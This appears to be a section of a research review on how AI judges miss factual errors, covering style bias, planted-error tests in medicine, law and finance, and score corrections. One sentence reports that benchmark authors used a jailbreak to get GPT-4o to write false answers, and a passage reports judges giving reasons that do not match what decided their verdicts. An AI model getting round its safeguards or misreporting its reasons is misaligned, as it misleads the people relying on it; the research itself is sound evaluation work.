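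The judge had to choose a reason for each objection from a list. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge's reason was that a newer document had replaced the cited one. A judge that chose "content error" got no credit, because it hadn't identified what was wrong.

In a pilot where Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only the citation, it objected to all 24 faulty answers but gave the right reason for only 11. Counting every objection would have put its detection rate at 100% instead of 46%. When the judges could read summaries of both documents, counting every objection gave almost the same result as counting only those with the right reason. Checking the stated reason thus mattered most when the judge had little information, as is also the case for a judge that lacks domain knowledge.

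Gemini also objected to 22 of the 48 correct answers that cited the new standard, but never on the grounds that the standard was out of date. A judge that objects this often will object to many faulty answers without having found the fault. Its verdict is then right for the wrong reason, as when DeLucia and colleagues' judges and clinicians called an answer incomplete but cited different omissions. This isn't a miss by definition, but the judge could miss the same error in an answer that gives it nothing else to object to.

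In the worked example, suppose that 20 of the 110 correct verdicts came about this way. The judge then noticed 130 errors rather than 150, so d falls to 0.65 and w to 0.69. The formula now gives 55%, although the judge preferred only 45% of the faulty answers. The extra ten points come from the 20 lucky verdicts, which the formula counts as misses because the judge didn't notice the errors.

It is harder to tell why a judge missed an error when it raises no objection. With only the document summaries, Gemini caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. Shah and colleagues then added a line from an incomplete record that wrongly listed the old standards as in force. Gemini caught one and passed the other 23 without comment. When they later let judges report a conflict between the record and the documents, Gemini did so for 14 of the 24. It had apparently been able to detect many of the conflicts it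 had passed without comment, although the new option may have prompted it to look. The other three judges used the option for three citations at most. Some of the 50 misses in the worked example might therefore belong with the 40 where the judge saw the error.

A judge's stated reasons may also not include what decided its verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented dates to answers and found that judges favoured those labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950, but explained their choices by clarity, fluency or completeness rather than the dates. Correctly naming an error is good evidence that the judge noticed it, but praise for the writing is much weaker evidence that the writing decided the verdict. A better test is to change the writing and see whether the verdict changes.

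### Disputed and outdated standards

The counterfactual test assumes that experts agree on the error. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes a Thai bar-exam essay that reached an acceptable conclusion without naming Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. One examiner gave it 1 point, another 7 and a third 8. Three model judges gave it 5.5 or 6, and all mentioned the missing section.

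The judges look far too lenient compared with the examiner who gave 1 point, and slightly strict compared with the other two. Neither difference is a knowledge gap, because telling the judges about Section 1023/1 would add nothing to what they had already written. The examiners disagreed about how much the omission mattered, so w has no single correct value, and researchers have to state whose standard they are using.

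A judge's knowledge can also be outdated if a guideline changed after training. In April 2024 the US Preventive Services Task Force lowered the age at which it recommends starting regular mammograms from 50 to 40. A judge trained on older text may pass an answer that tells a 42-year-old to wait until she is 50. If supplying the new guideline changes the verdict, the case meets the definition of a knowledge gap, and a developer can fix it by supplying the guideline.

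The supplied fact has to include the date, because the same advice followed the guideline in 2023. In Shah and colleagues' pilot, the open model Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of 48 outdated citations but also rejected 43 of 48 that were valid on the relevant date, so it was mostly objecting to old documents. The experts' labels need dates too, because a judge that applies the new guideline will appear to raise a false alarm when scored against labels written before the change.

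### When style stands in for a missing fact

If a judge doesn't know that dried apricots are a problem in kidney disease, it may see no error in either answer and so pick the more detailed one. An observer would then record a stylistic preference, but the judge might have ignored the style if it had known the fact.

In such a case, more than one change can fix the same verdict. Supplying the contraindication would lead the judge to reject the dabigatran answer. Rewriting the two answers in the same style might also do so, by removing the only difference the judge could detect. The shares of misses attributed to knowledge and to style can therefore add up to more than 100%. To test whether the judge relied on style only because it lacked the fact, a researcher can supply the fact and then vary the style. If it did, style should no longer affect the verdict. If the judge still prefers the polished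 answer, as in the 40 cases where it had named the error, missing knowledge isn't the explanation.

The evidence for such a fallback is indirect. *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024) found that irrelevant features swayed judges more on general preference data than on factual questions, and suggested that smaller differences in quality between answers leave more room for bias. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), irrelevant labels had stronger effects on judgments of creative writing, where the criteria are more open, than on judgments of factual explanations. Neither result shows what the judges knew, and the effects may have been weaker on factual material simply because wrong answers were more obvious there.

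*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) examined judges that compare answers about images and tend to prefer the more informative one. When the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, the judges were right more than 65% of the time. When it was wrong in half the pairs, they did only slightly better than guessing. A judge that always chose the more informative answer, without looking at the image, would score 68% on the first set of pairs and 50% on the second. These judges had the image, so they may have relied on informativeness even where they could have found the error by checking.

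In Cai and colleagues' study, persuasive explanations lowered judges' rejection of wrong answers by 12.5 points on the main set, where the judges answered about half the questions correctly, and by about 7 points on the easy set, where they answered 93.2% correctly. That fits the idea that judges rely more on presentation when they don't know the answer. But the comparison is rough. Rejection rates started at 42% on the main set and 84% on the easy set, and the odds of rejection fell by similar proportions, roughly 42% and 36%. The easy set also used deliberately wrong answers, while those in the main set were a model's own mistakes. Persuasion clearly worked on judges that could answer the questions themselves, so a lack of knowledge can't account for all of its effect.

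## Judges that prefer polish to correctness

The other main explanation for a miss is that the judge could identify the error but bases its verdict on the writing. In the strongest form of this explanation, missing knowledge causes few misses. A judge that passes the dabigatran answer would know about the contraindication but deduct very little for one bad sentence in an otherwise excellent answer. If that's right, adding a drug reference to the prompt would change few verdicts, and a judge with more medical knowledge would miss nearly as many errors.

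Good writing is not a reliable guide to correctness, because models can write well even when they are wrong. Karp and colleagues report that the committee in the Polish exam thought highly of the models' style and language despite their legal errors.

### One wrong fact against a change of tone

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) compared how heavily a judge penalizes factual errors and unwelcome styles. The researchers altered one small model's answers to Arena-Hard, a set of 500 questions on which a judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4. In one version, they changed an important fact in every answer, for instance by turning a condition that always holds into one that never does. In other versions, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answers in different styles, under instructions to leave the facts alone. GPT-4o-mini also served as the judge.

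The wrong facts lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible lowered it by 63%, and an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

These changes differ in size as well as in kind. The sarcasm affected every sentence, while the error affected one fact, and heavy compression probably removed useful content along with the padding. Feuer and colleagues also didn't check whether the judge had the relevant knowledge, so the 13% could mean that GPT-4o-mini missed most of the errors, or that it detected them but gave them little weight.

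They also asked four judges to rate answers on five criteria and overall. The models' style scores correlated almost perfectly with their overall scores (0.999), compared with 0.88 for correctness. But the same judge gave all the scores, so a good overall impression may have raised the style score rather than the other way round.

*Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (Chen et al., 2024) found that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and AI judges, according to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). An AI judge that agrees with people may therefore share their bias toward polish.

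### Varying the error and the style separately

A cleaner test writes the same answer in four ways. For the patient with the mechanical heart valve, a researcher would write a correct answer in plain prose and in polished prose, then insert the dabigatran error into both. The pairs measure different things:

| The judge compares | What the result measures |
|---|---|
| Correct and faulty answers, both plain or both polished | Detection of the error |
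| Plain and polished answers, both correct | Style preference with no error at stake |
| A correct plain answer and a faulty polished one | Whether style outweighs the error |

When the judge grades one answer at a time, the researcher compares its miss rate on plain and polished faulty answers, and its false-alarm rate on plain and polished correct answers. If polish lowers the false-alarm rate as much as it raises the miss rate, it has made the judge more lenient but no worse at telling right from wrong.

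*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) applied this kind of design to nearly 40 reward models, which are judges trained on preferences to return a single score. For each factual question, GPT-4o wrote a correct answer and a version with an error, and people checked both. Each answer appeared in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. Each question therefore had nine pairings of a correct answer with a faulty one.

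One example concerns Schrödinger's cat, which illustrates quantum superposition. A reward model scored the correct answer at 4.48. When the answer named entanglement instead, the score fell by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average score on the benchmark. This is how often it preferred the correct answer:

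| Subject | Faulty answer more elaborate | Same style | Correct answer more elaborate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (chat) | 34% | 80% | 95% | 70% |
| Maths | 28% | 66% | 88% | 61% |
| Code | 31% | 57% | 76% | 54% |

We can use the same-style column to estimate how often the model could tell the two answers apart. Suppose it guesses whenever it can't. Then 80% accuracy on factual questions means that it recognised the correct answer in 60 of 100 pairs and guessed on the other 40, getting half of them right. If the faulty answer is the more elaborate one, suppose the model picks it in all 40 of the pairs where it would otherwise guess. It should still get 60 pairs right, but it got only 34. So in at least 26 pairs, about 40% of its 66 misses, style led the model to choose the wrong answer even though it could recognise the correct one.

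For maths and code, the same calculation gives a very different result. The model recognised the correct answer in about 32 of 100 maths pairs and 14 of 100 code pairs. When the faulty answer was more elaborate, it got 28 and 31 right. Nearly all of these misses could have come from pairs where the model had no idea which answer was correct and fell back on style, rather than from style overriding what it knew.

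Another model in the benchmark, SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, had the opposite bias, toward plainer answers. On factual questions where the styles matched, it did about as well as Skywork (83%). Its accuracy was 80% when the faulty answer was more elaborate and 73% when the correct answer was. So although the two judges had a similar ability to detect errors, SOLAR missed 20 of every 100 polished errors and Skywork missed 66.

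This is the best evidence for the style explanation, but it has limits. The reward models are small, date from 2024, and score an answer without reasoning about it first. Same-style accuracy is also only a rough measure of their knowledge, because nobody tested them on the facts directly. Liu and colleagues got GPT-4o to write the false answers by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's training, and the resulting text may contain clues that help a judge reject it even if it lacks the relevant knowledge.

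### Judges from 2025 and 2026

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark based on their distinction between judgment errors and judgment biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had already compared. A model then rewrote each pair to add a feature, such as length, citations, formatting or a confident tone, to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. Other tests kept the answers' wording but changed their order or added a note about what most people prefer. The main measure, the flip rate, counts only verdicts that were right before the change and wrong after it.

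Across all 12 kinds of change, the average flip rate was 35% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12% for o4-mini and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The rates varied widely by kind of change. Extra length flipped 31% of o4-mini's correct verdicts but 11% of Claude's. Better formatting flipped 22% of Claude's, while citations flipped only 3%.

Starting from correct verdicts only partly excludes cases where the judge couldn't tell which answer was better, because a judge that guesses between two answers is right half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 84% of the original pairs right and 16% wrong. If it guessed on the pairs it couldn't judge, it would have guessed right about as often as wrong, so about 16 of every 84 correct verdicts, or 19%, were lucky guesses. That's more than the 10% that flipped, so style may have changed only verdicts that were guesses.

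Of 4,504 verdicts, Claude changed 384 from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about two points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell from 69% to 48%. A verdict counts as right here if it matched human preferences, which depend on much besides factual accuracy.

A judge that strongly prefers formatted text doesn't necessarily miss many errors. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in Markdown and one in plain prose. On a scale where 0 means no preference and 1 means always choosing Markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.68 and GPT-4o only 0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for the judge that favored it most.

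Soumik also ran the judges on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 84% right and GPT-4o 73%, although GPT-4o should have done best if formatting preferences drove mistakes. Gemini apparently chose by formatting when the answers were otherwise equal, and relied more on substance when they weren't. However, LLMBar doesn't put its errors in Markdown, so the two tests don't measure quite the same weakness.

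By October 2026, some of the classic biases had weakened or reversed. Lukassen and colleagues tested seven judges, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Beyond the changes that come from repeating a prompt, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6% of the newer judges' verdicts, compared with 37% and 21% for the two judges from 2024. The newer judges also penalized padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded.

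Tone still mattered a great deal. For maths and science questions, the researchers used pairs of correct answers in which one was clearer. Some versions had padding, and others had a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. Most of the rewrites came from CALM, an earlier benchmark of judges' biases, whose developers produced them with GPT-4-Turbo. One angry rewrite begins, "Seriously? Do I have to spell it out for you?" Averaged over these tests, GPT-6.1 Sol's rate of choosing the clearer answer fell from 94% to 77%, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's fell from 97% to 84%.

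Both answers were correct, so the judges didn't miss a factual error in these verdicts. An angry explanation may also be less clear, and if so the judge was right to mark it down. Adding an invented citation to the better answer made the newer judges less likely to choose it, but distrusting a made-up source is reasonable. The results do show that a current judge is unlikely to pass the dabigatran answer merely because it is long or cites a textbook, though it might still prefer that answer to a correct one written in an irritable tone.

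The same study tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing a verdict. In most of the tests, irrelevant changes flipped 30% of the verdicts these models gave with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. So style mostly changed close verdicts, as we'd expect if judges rely on it when they know too little. But emotional tone, and citations added to the better answer, overturned even confident verdicts.

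### Telling the judge to ignore style

The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to grade only correctness. *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (Jadhav, Danve and Shaw, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The researchers wrote answers to 60 questions in maths, programming and essay writing, then produced versions with the same content but with grammar mistakes, slang or non-native phrasing. The prompt told the models to ignore these differences.

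In maths and programming, the rougher versions lost at most 0.4 points out of 10 on average. In essays, slang lowered grades by 1.9 points with Llama and 1.2 with Qwen. The instruction didn't remove the effect of style on essay grades, but Jadhav and colleagues didn't test grading without the instruction, so we can't tell whether it helped. In maths, the instruction may have worked, or style may have mattered little anyway, since a grader can check "x = 4" however the student phrases it.

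They also didn't plant errors, so the experiment measures how harshly a judge treats good content in rough prose. A judge could stop penalising slang and still overrate a polished answer that contains a mistake.

Instructions failed in other studies too. The judges in Lukassen and colleagues' tests were told to ignore length, but padding the better answer still changed the verdicts of all five 2026 models. *The Silent Judge* prompted GPT-4o to consider correctness and clarity when comparing explanations. GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when a label attributed that answer to a human expert and the other to an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were swapped. The answers hadn't changed, so GPT-4o's knowledge of the subject can't explain the difference.

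Asking the judge to reason step by step works somewhat better. In Soumik's tests, it reduced Claude Sonnet 4's preference for Markdown from 0.68 to 0.49 and raised its LLMBar score from 74% to 87%. But a longer prompt, which added a rubric and asked for the comparison in both orders, raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58% to 70% even though its preference for Markdown rose slightly, to 0.73. That improvement must have come from something other than resistance to formatting.

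### Training the preference away, or removing the style

Zhou and colleagues tried to train the preference out of a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. They generated wrong answers with attractive features and rewarded the judge for rejecting them. The judge's flip rate was 11%, compared with 21% after the same training without these examples.

The judge did not also become better at hard questions with objectively correct answers. On JudgeBench, a set of such questions, it scored 50%, compared with 53% for the version trained without the special examples. On RM-Bench the scores were 59% and 62%. If the judge had already known the right answers and style had kept it from using that knowledge, its scores should have risen. Resistance to style evidently doesn't give a judge the knowledge or reasoning it needs to find an error.

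The training may also have replaced one bias with another. The trained judge got 72% of the original pairs right but 77% of those in which the worse answer had gained an attractive feature. A judge that ignored such features would do about equally well on both. In the training examples, the attractive features belonged to the wrong answers, so the judge may have learned to treat polish as a sign of error. It might then flag a correct answer as wrong because it is well formatted.

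A developer can also rewrite all answers in one style before the judge sees them. RM-Bench gives an idea of how much this could help. When the faulty answer is more elaborate, matching the styles cuts Skywork's misses on factual questions from 66 to 20 per 100 pairs. But matching also removes the advantage that style gives the judge when the correct answer is more elaborate. Over an even mix of pairings, misses fall only from 30 to 20, about a third. They fall by 13% in maths and 5% in code.

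The misses that remain are roughly the most that missing knowledge could explain for this model. Some will be failures of reasoning, especially in maths and code, where finding a mistake often means working through the steps. But if the model has wrongly learned that Schrödinger's cat illustrates entanglement, rewriting the answers in the same style won't help it catch that mistake.

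## Tests with errors planted in correct answers

Researchers can test whether a judge detects factual errors by having it grade two versions of the same answer, which holds style constant. They insert one false statement into an answer that experts have verified, and experts confirm that the statement is an error. The judge then grades the original and altered versions in separate sessions. In the dabigatran case, the verified answer would recommend staying on warfarin, and the altered one would suggest dabigatran.

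Planting errors also saves experts' time. If 5% of a chatbot's answers contain an error, experts have to read about 2,000 answers to find 100 errors. To plant 100 errors, researchers need only 100 verified answers, and they know where each error is. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* applied the same method to an agent's actions.

A judge that objects to everything will catch every planted error, so the test also needs the correct originals. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, therefore counted how often a model both flagged a faulty clinical note and cleared its correct version. Tossing a coin for each note would get 25% of the pairs right, and 13 of the 15 open models they tested did worse than that on average. Gemma 3-4B flagged 94% of the faulty notes but also 93% of the correct ones, and got both right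 in under 5% of pairs. It still had one of the three highest F1 scores on one of the test sets, because F1, a standard measure, does not count the correct notes a model clears.

### Small edits in Korean answers

In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) built a test set called KUDGE, which includes questions on Korean history, culture and society. For the planted-error test, an annotator changed a word, a sentence or a paragraph in each of 88 highly rated answers, and three reviewers checked the changes. The researchers kept the 54 answers that all three reviewers agreed were wrong and dropped the 34 in which the reviewers couldn't identify an error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded the 54 answers one at a time, and the researchers read the judges' feedback to see whether it named the error.

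| Size of the edit | Answers | GPT-4o named the error | Claude 3.5 Sonnet named the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 34 | 1 | 0 |
| Sentence | 13 | 4 | 3 |
| Paragraph | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| All | 54 | 9 (17%) | 9 (17%) |

Larger edits disturb more of the answer. One paragraph-level edit swapped the features of Korean and French gardens throughout, which reversed the whole comparison. One word-level edit moved the start of Japanese colonial rule in Korea from 1910 to 1110 and left the rest intact. Son and colleagues conclude that judges may be able to assess logic and coherence but are less suited to checking facts.

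A lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain why a judge would miss an error like the colonial date. The correct year is well known, and a colonial period of 835 years should look odd even to someone who has never studied Korea. The judges also did better when they saw the original and altered answers side by side, which showed them where the answers differed but not which one was true. GPT-4o named the real error in 26 of the 54 pairs, and Claude in 32.

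Some of those successes were probably guesses, since GPT-4o gave invented reasons for its choice in 13 pairs and Claude in 16. But if we subtract one success for every invented reason, GPT-4o still has 13 and Claude 16, compared with nine each when they graded single answers. So the judges apparently knew some of the facts they had failed to use.

The 17% figure has other weaknesses as a measure of knowledge. The judges' instructions were to grade against a rubric rather than to check facts, so they may have noticed some errors without mentioning them. On the other hand, the reviewers' check removed almost 40% of the altered answers, probably including some of the subtlest errors.

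The prompt for single answers also included a reference answer, but that answer didn't necessarily mention the altered fact. The judge's task is much easier when the reference does mention it. In *BIOME-Bench* (2025), a biology benchmark, researchers made two versions of each reference answer: a paraphrase, and a fluent version with the wrong molecules or interactions. Qwen3-32B, which could see the reference, gave the paraphrases an average of 4.89 out of 5 and the faulty versions 2.82. A judge can tell the two apart by comparing them with the reference, without knowing much biology.

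### Doctors and models on the same notes

Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, had AI models and two doctors look for planted errors in the same clinical notes. Each note was either correct or contained one error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. Some notes came from medical exam questions, with a wrong answer option written into the case. Others were real hospital notes in which medical students had replaced a term. The doctors checked 569 of the 925 test notes.

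Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill (2026), in *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes*, later ran newer models on the full test set. The table gives the share of notes that each doctor or model classified correctly as faulty or not:

| | Exam cases | Hospital notes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 81.3% | 76.0% | 79.6% |
| Doctor 2 | 68.9% | 77.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.5% | 75.0% | 70.2% |
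| o1-preview | 72.9% | 57.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5 | 72.0% | 57.6% | 66.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 71.9% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 with an optimised prompt | 81.6% | 72.9% | 78.5% |

The mistakes behind these figures are very different. Counts worked out from Ben Abacha and colleagues' results show that o1-preview caught 452 of the 475 errors (95%) but recognized only 172 of the 450 correct notes as correct (38%). Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 297 errors (63%) and recognized 352 correct notes (78%). One doctor caught between 72% and 83% of errors, depending on the type, and the other caught between 43% and 82%. If only the share of errors caught were measured, o1-preview would look far better than either doctor.

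Myles and colleagues improved the prompt with an automatic method, which raised GPT-5's accuracy by almost 12 points. The new prompt included an instruction to accept reasonable variations in practice and correct only what was clearly wrong. GPT-5 then raised fewer false alarms but missed slightly more errors. The prompt also contained three short pieces of medical guidance, including the usual cause of one kind of heart infection. This guidance can't have applied to more than a few of the 925 notes, so most of the improvement probably came from a better standard for flagging errors rather than from new knowledge.

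For the weaker models in Zhang and Beheshti's study, a lack of knowledge is more plausible. When these models flagged both versions of an exam case, they cited the altered sentence in the faulty note 70% of the time on average. In 38% of such pairs, they cited the matching sentence in the correct note too. A model might do this because it can tell which sentence matters but doesn't know which diagnosis is right. It might also have the facts but reason badly about them, or cite the diagnosis only because it is the most prominent statement in the note. GPT-5 mini got both versions right in 42% of the exam pairs, compared with 24% for the best open model.

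### Which errors need domain knowledge

Errors of the same kind may or may not require domain knowledge to find, because the text itself sometimes exposes the error, as it did with the miscounted tablets. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) planted such errors in research papers, each contradicting another part of the same paper. In *MedErrBench*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked with clinicians to define ten types of medical error, most of which only a reader with medical training can recognise. Several of the table's examples come from these two studies.

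| Kind of error | Attention is enough | Domain knowledge is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | The abstract reports a 2.5× speed-up and the results 2.25× | A note treats an HbA1c of 5.2%, a normal blood-sugar result, as diabetes |
| Wrong entity | A scan report describes the left kidney, then concludes that the right one is diseased | A note blames syphilis on the wrong bacterium |
| Outdated rule | The prompt states that a newer rule has replaced the one cited | Nothing in the prompt mentions the newer rule |
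| Omission | A summary leaves out an allergy listed in the patient's record | An answer about a drug leaves out a danger that the prompt doesn't mention |
| Wrong procedure | A paper describes separate training and test data, then says it used the same data for both | A note recommends only observation for a patient with a major heart attack |

AI judges can do well on errors that take little more than attention to catch. The review *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test by Gertz and colleagues on 200 radiology reports with planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. GPT-4 caught 82.7% of the errors, senior radiologists caught 89.3%, and less senior doctors caught 80.0%. But *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* (Akinci D'Antonoli, Adams and colleagues, 2026) reports that two newer models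 failed on clinically relevant radiology errors when the prompt gave no examples.

In MEDEC, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 15 of 18 wrong organisms but only about 60% of wrong diagnoses, treatments and management decisions. The doctors caught 73% and 43% of the wrong organisms they were shown, though they also saw very few. The link between a disease and its cause is often a single textbook fact, whereas a management decision also depends on the patient's symptoms and results. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025) reports that the model o1-mini missed a conflict between a recommendation and earlier findings about the patient's circulation, while physicians consistently flagged such subtle inconsistencies. In MedErrBench, 91% of the English cases require several steps of reasoning, so a judge could know every relevant fact and still miss the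 error.

Shah and colleagues found that four judges each caught 47 or 48 of 48 outdated internet standards when the prompt included a correct record of which standards had replaced which. With only the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, they caught between 31 and 46. Gemma 4 26B caught 29 of 33 when the old and new titles were nearly identical, but only 2 of 15 when they differed. It seems to have relied on the resemblance between the documents rather than knowledge of which standards were current.

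Omissions are especially hard to catch because the text contains no false statement for the judge to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so some systems may have scored well by raising many objections.

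*Beyond Case Law* (2026) found a similar weakness in AI judging of Korean legal answers. The AI judge often accepted generic answers that didn't name a necessary body, such as the Ministry of National Defense, while human evaluators marked them down. The researchers hadn't planted these omissions; the models that wrote the answers had made them.

### Correcting a score for misses

To correct a judge's scores, we need its detection rate, q0, and the chance that it passes a correct answer, q1. The answers it passes are a mixture of correct answers and misses:

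observed pass rate = q1 × true accuracy + (1 − q0) × (1 − true accuracy)

Solving for true accuracy gives the correction that Lee and colleagues recommend:

true accuracy = (observed pass rate + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Suppose a judge passes 760 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers. In a planted-error test, the same judge passed 90% of the correct answers and failed 80% of the faulty ones. The estimated share of correct answers is then (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1), or 80%. By this estimate, the judge passed 720 of 800 correct answers and 40 of 200 wrong ones. The raw score of 76% is slightly too low because the judge wrongly failed 80 answers and wrongly passed only 40.

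If the chatbot's own mistakes are harder to spot than the planted ones and the judge fails only half of them, q0 is 0.50, and the same pass rate implies a true accuracy of 0.26 / 0.40, or 65%. In that case, the chatbot has given 350 wrong answers, and the judge has passed 175 of them. The raw score is now 11 points too high, and the correction based on planted errors raises it further, to 80%.

The correction is also unstable when a judge is weak. If a judge fails 17% of wrong answers and passes 90% of correct ones, the denominator is only 0.07, so a one-point change in the pass rate moves the estimate by about 15 points. If q0 and q1 add up to 1, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often, and its pass rate can't be used to estimate accuracy.

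The test set and the chatbot's answers don't need to contain the same proportion of errors, because q0 describes only wrong answers and q1 only correct ones. But the errors in both sets must be equally easy for the judge to catch.

### Why natural errors may be harder or easier to catch

A planted error is often easier to spot because the rest of the answer is correct and may contradict it. In MEDEC's hospital notes, every planted error had to conflict with at least two other parts of the note. A chatbot that wrongly recommends dabigatran may go on to explain its dose and advantages, so the rest of the answer supports the mistake. Karp and colleagues report that on the Polish exam, the models' factual correctness averaged 72%, but their legal reasoning was accurate less than 40% of the time. Changing one article number in a sound judgment wouldn't reproduce mistakes made throughout an argument.

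The judge may also accept the chatbot's false claim if both models learned it from similar text. People who plant errors choose statements they know to be false, and reviewers then discard any they can't recognise as errors. The test may therefore leave out the mistakes that the two models share.

Natural errors can also be easier to catch than a single one-word edit. A chatbot that makes one mistake may make several in the same answer, and the judge needs to find only one of them to fail the answer.

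Editing a correct answer to plant an error may leave clues that give the error away, particularly when a model does the editing. Language models inserted the errors in *FLAWS* (2025), a set of 713 paper-error pairs, and its developers had to guard against such clues. Shah and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the date in the question and keeping the answer the same.

Planted and natural errors also differ in kind. According to Zhang and Beheshti, the public sets of paired clinical notes contain only substitutions, where one statement replaces another. We therefore can't use a q0 measured on these notes to estimate how often a judge would notice an omission, such as a missing warning.

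Results on one set of planted errors don't carry over well even to another such set. GPT-5 did far worse on MEDEC's hospital notes than on its exam cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the hospital notes. Ben Abacha and colleagues saw a drop like GPT-5's in o1-preview and suggest that its training data may have included the exam material, which is public.

Judges can also do well on natural errors. Mishra and colleagues had people mark the flawed steps in models' legal reasoning about US civil procedure. A system built on GPT-4o, with the relevant rules in its prompt, caught 84% to 91% of the flawed steps and passed 86% to 94% of the sound ones, depending on which model had written them. This is well above what GPT-4o achieved on KUDGE, but the subject, the prompt and the size of the errors all differed. No study seems to have tested the same judge on planted and natural errors in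 the same field, so we don't know how much judges' accuracy usually differs between the two.

The safer way to estimate q0 is to have experts mark a sample of the chatbot's own answers. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten correct and ten wrong answers, then using the judge's error rates on these to decide how many more of each to collect. Existing records can sometimes supply the errors. For *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected 4,480 radiology reports with records of the changes made to them. But such records contain only the errors that somebody noticed, and a judge may do worse on the rest.

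## Grading questions the judge cannot answer itself

A planted-error test measures how often a judge catches errors, but not whether it had the relevant knowledge. To check this, a researcher can ask the judge to answer the question itself before it grades other models' answers. If the judge answers incorrectly and also grades badly, a lack of knowledge may explain both failures.

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2026) tried this in finance in *No Free Labels*. They worked with analysts at a financial services company to build BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with expert reference answers. They added the maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, after correcting the wrong reference answers. People then marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect, and the researchers released these verdicts as the VERDICTS dataset.

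In one question, a business leases telephones for its sales staff in April 2023. It pays $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of each of the next two years. The model must calculate the effect on the 2023 accounts. Under IFRS 16, an international accounting standard, the business can spread the cost of leasing low-value items such as telephones evenly over the lease. The total is $21,000 over 24 months, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. A model might get this wrong because it doesn't know the rule for low-value items, or because it miscounts the months.

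### Splitting the questions

Krumdick and colleagues used five models from 2024 as judges. For each judge, they separated the questions it had answered correctly from those it had not, then measured its agreement with the human verdicts in each group. The table shows that agreement, as kappa, for choosing the more correct of two answers. The judge saw no reference answer, one it had written itself, or one from an expert (the researchers wrote the corrected reference answers for MT-Bench).

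| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own | Expert | Answered wrongly: no reference | Own | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi 4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

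Without a reference answer, every judge agreed less with people on questions it had answered wrongly, and Phi 4 did no better than chance. Giving the judges expert references closed most of the gap.

We can turn these figures into approximate miss rates. If exactly one answer in each pair is right, and it is equally likely to come first or second, kappa is twice the accuracy minus one. Under these assumptions, GPT-4o preferred the wrong answer in about 11% of pairs when it could answer the question and 35% when it couldn't. With expert references, the rates fell to about 4% and 8.5%.

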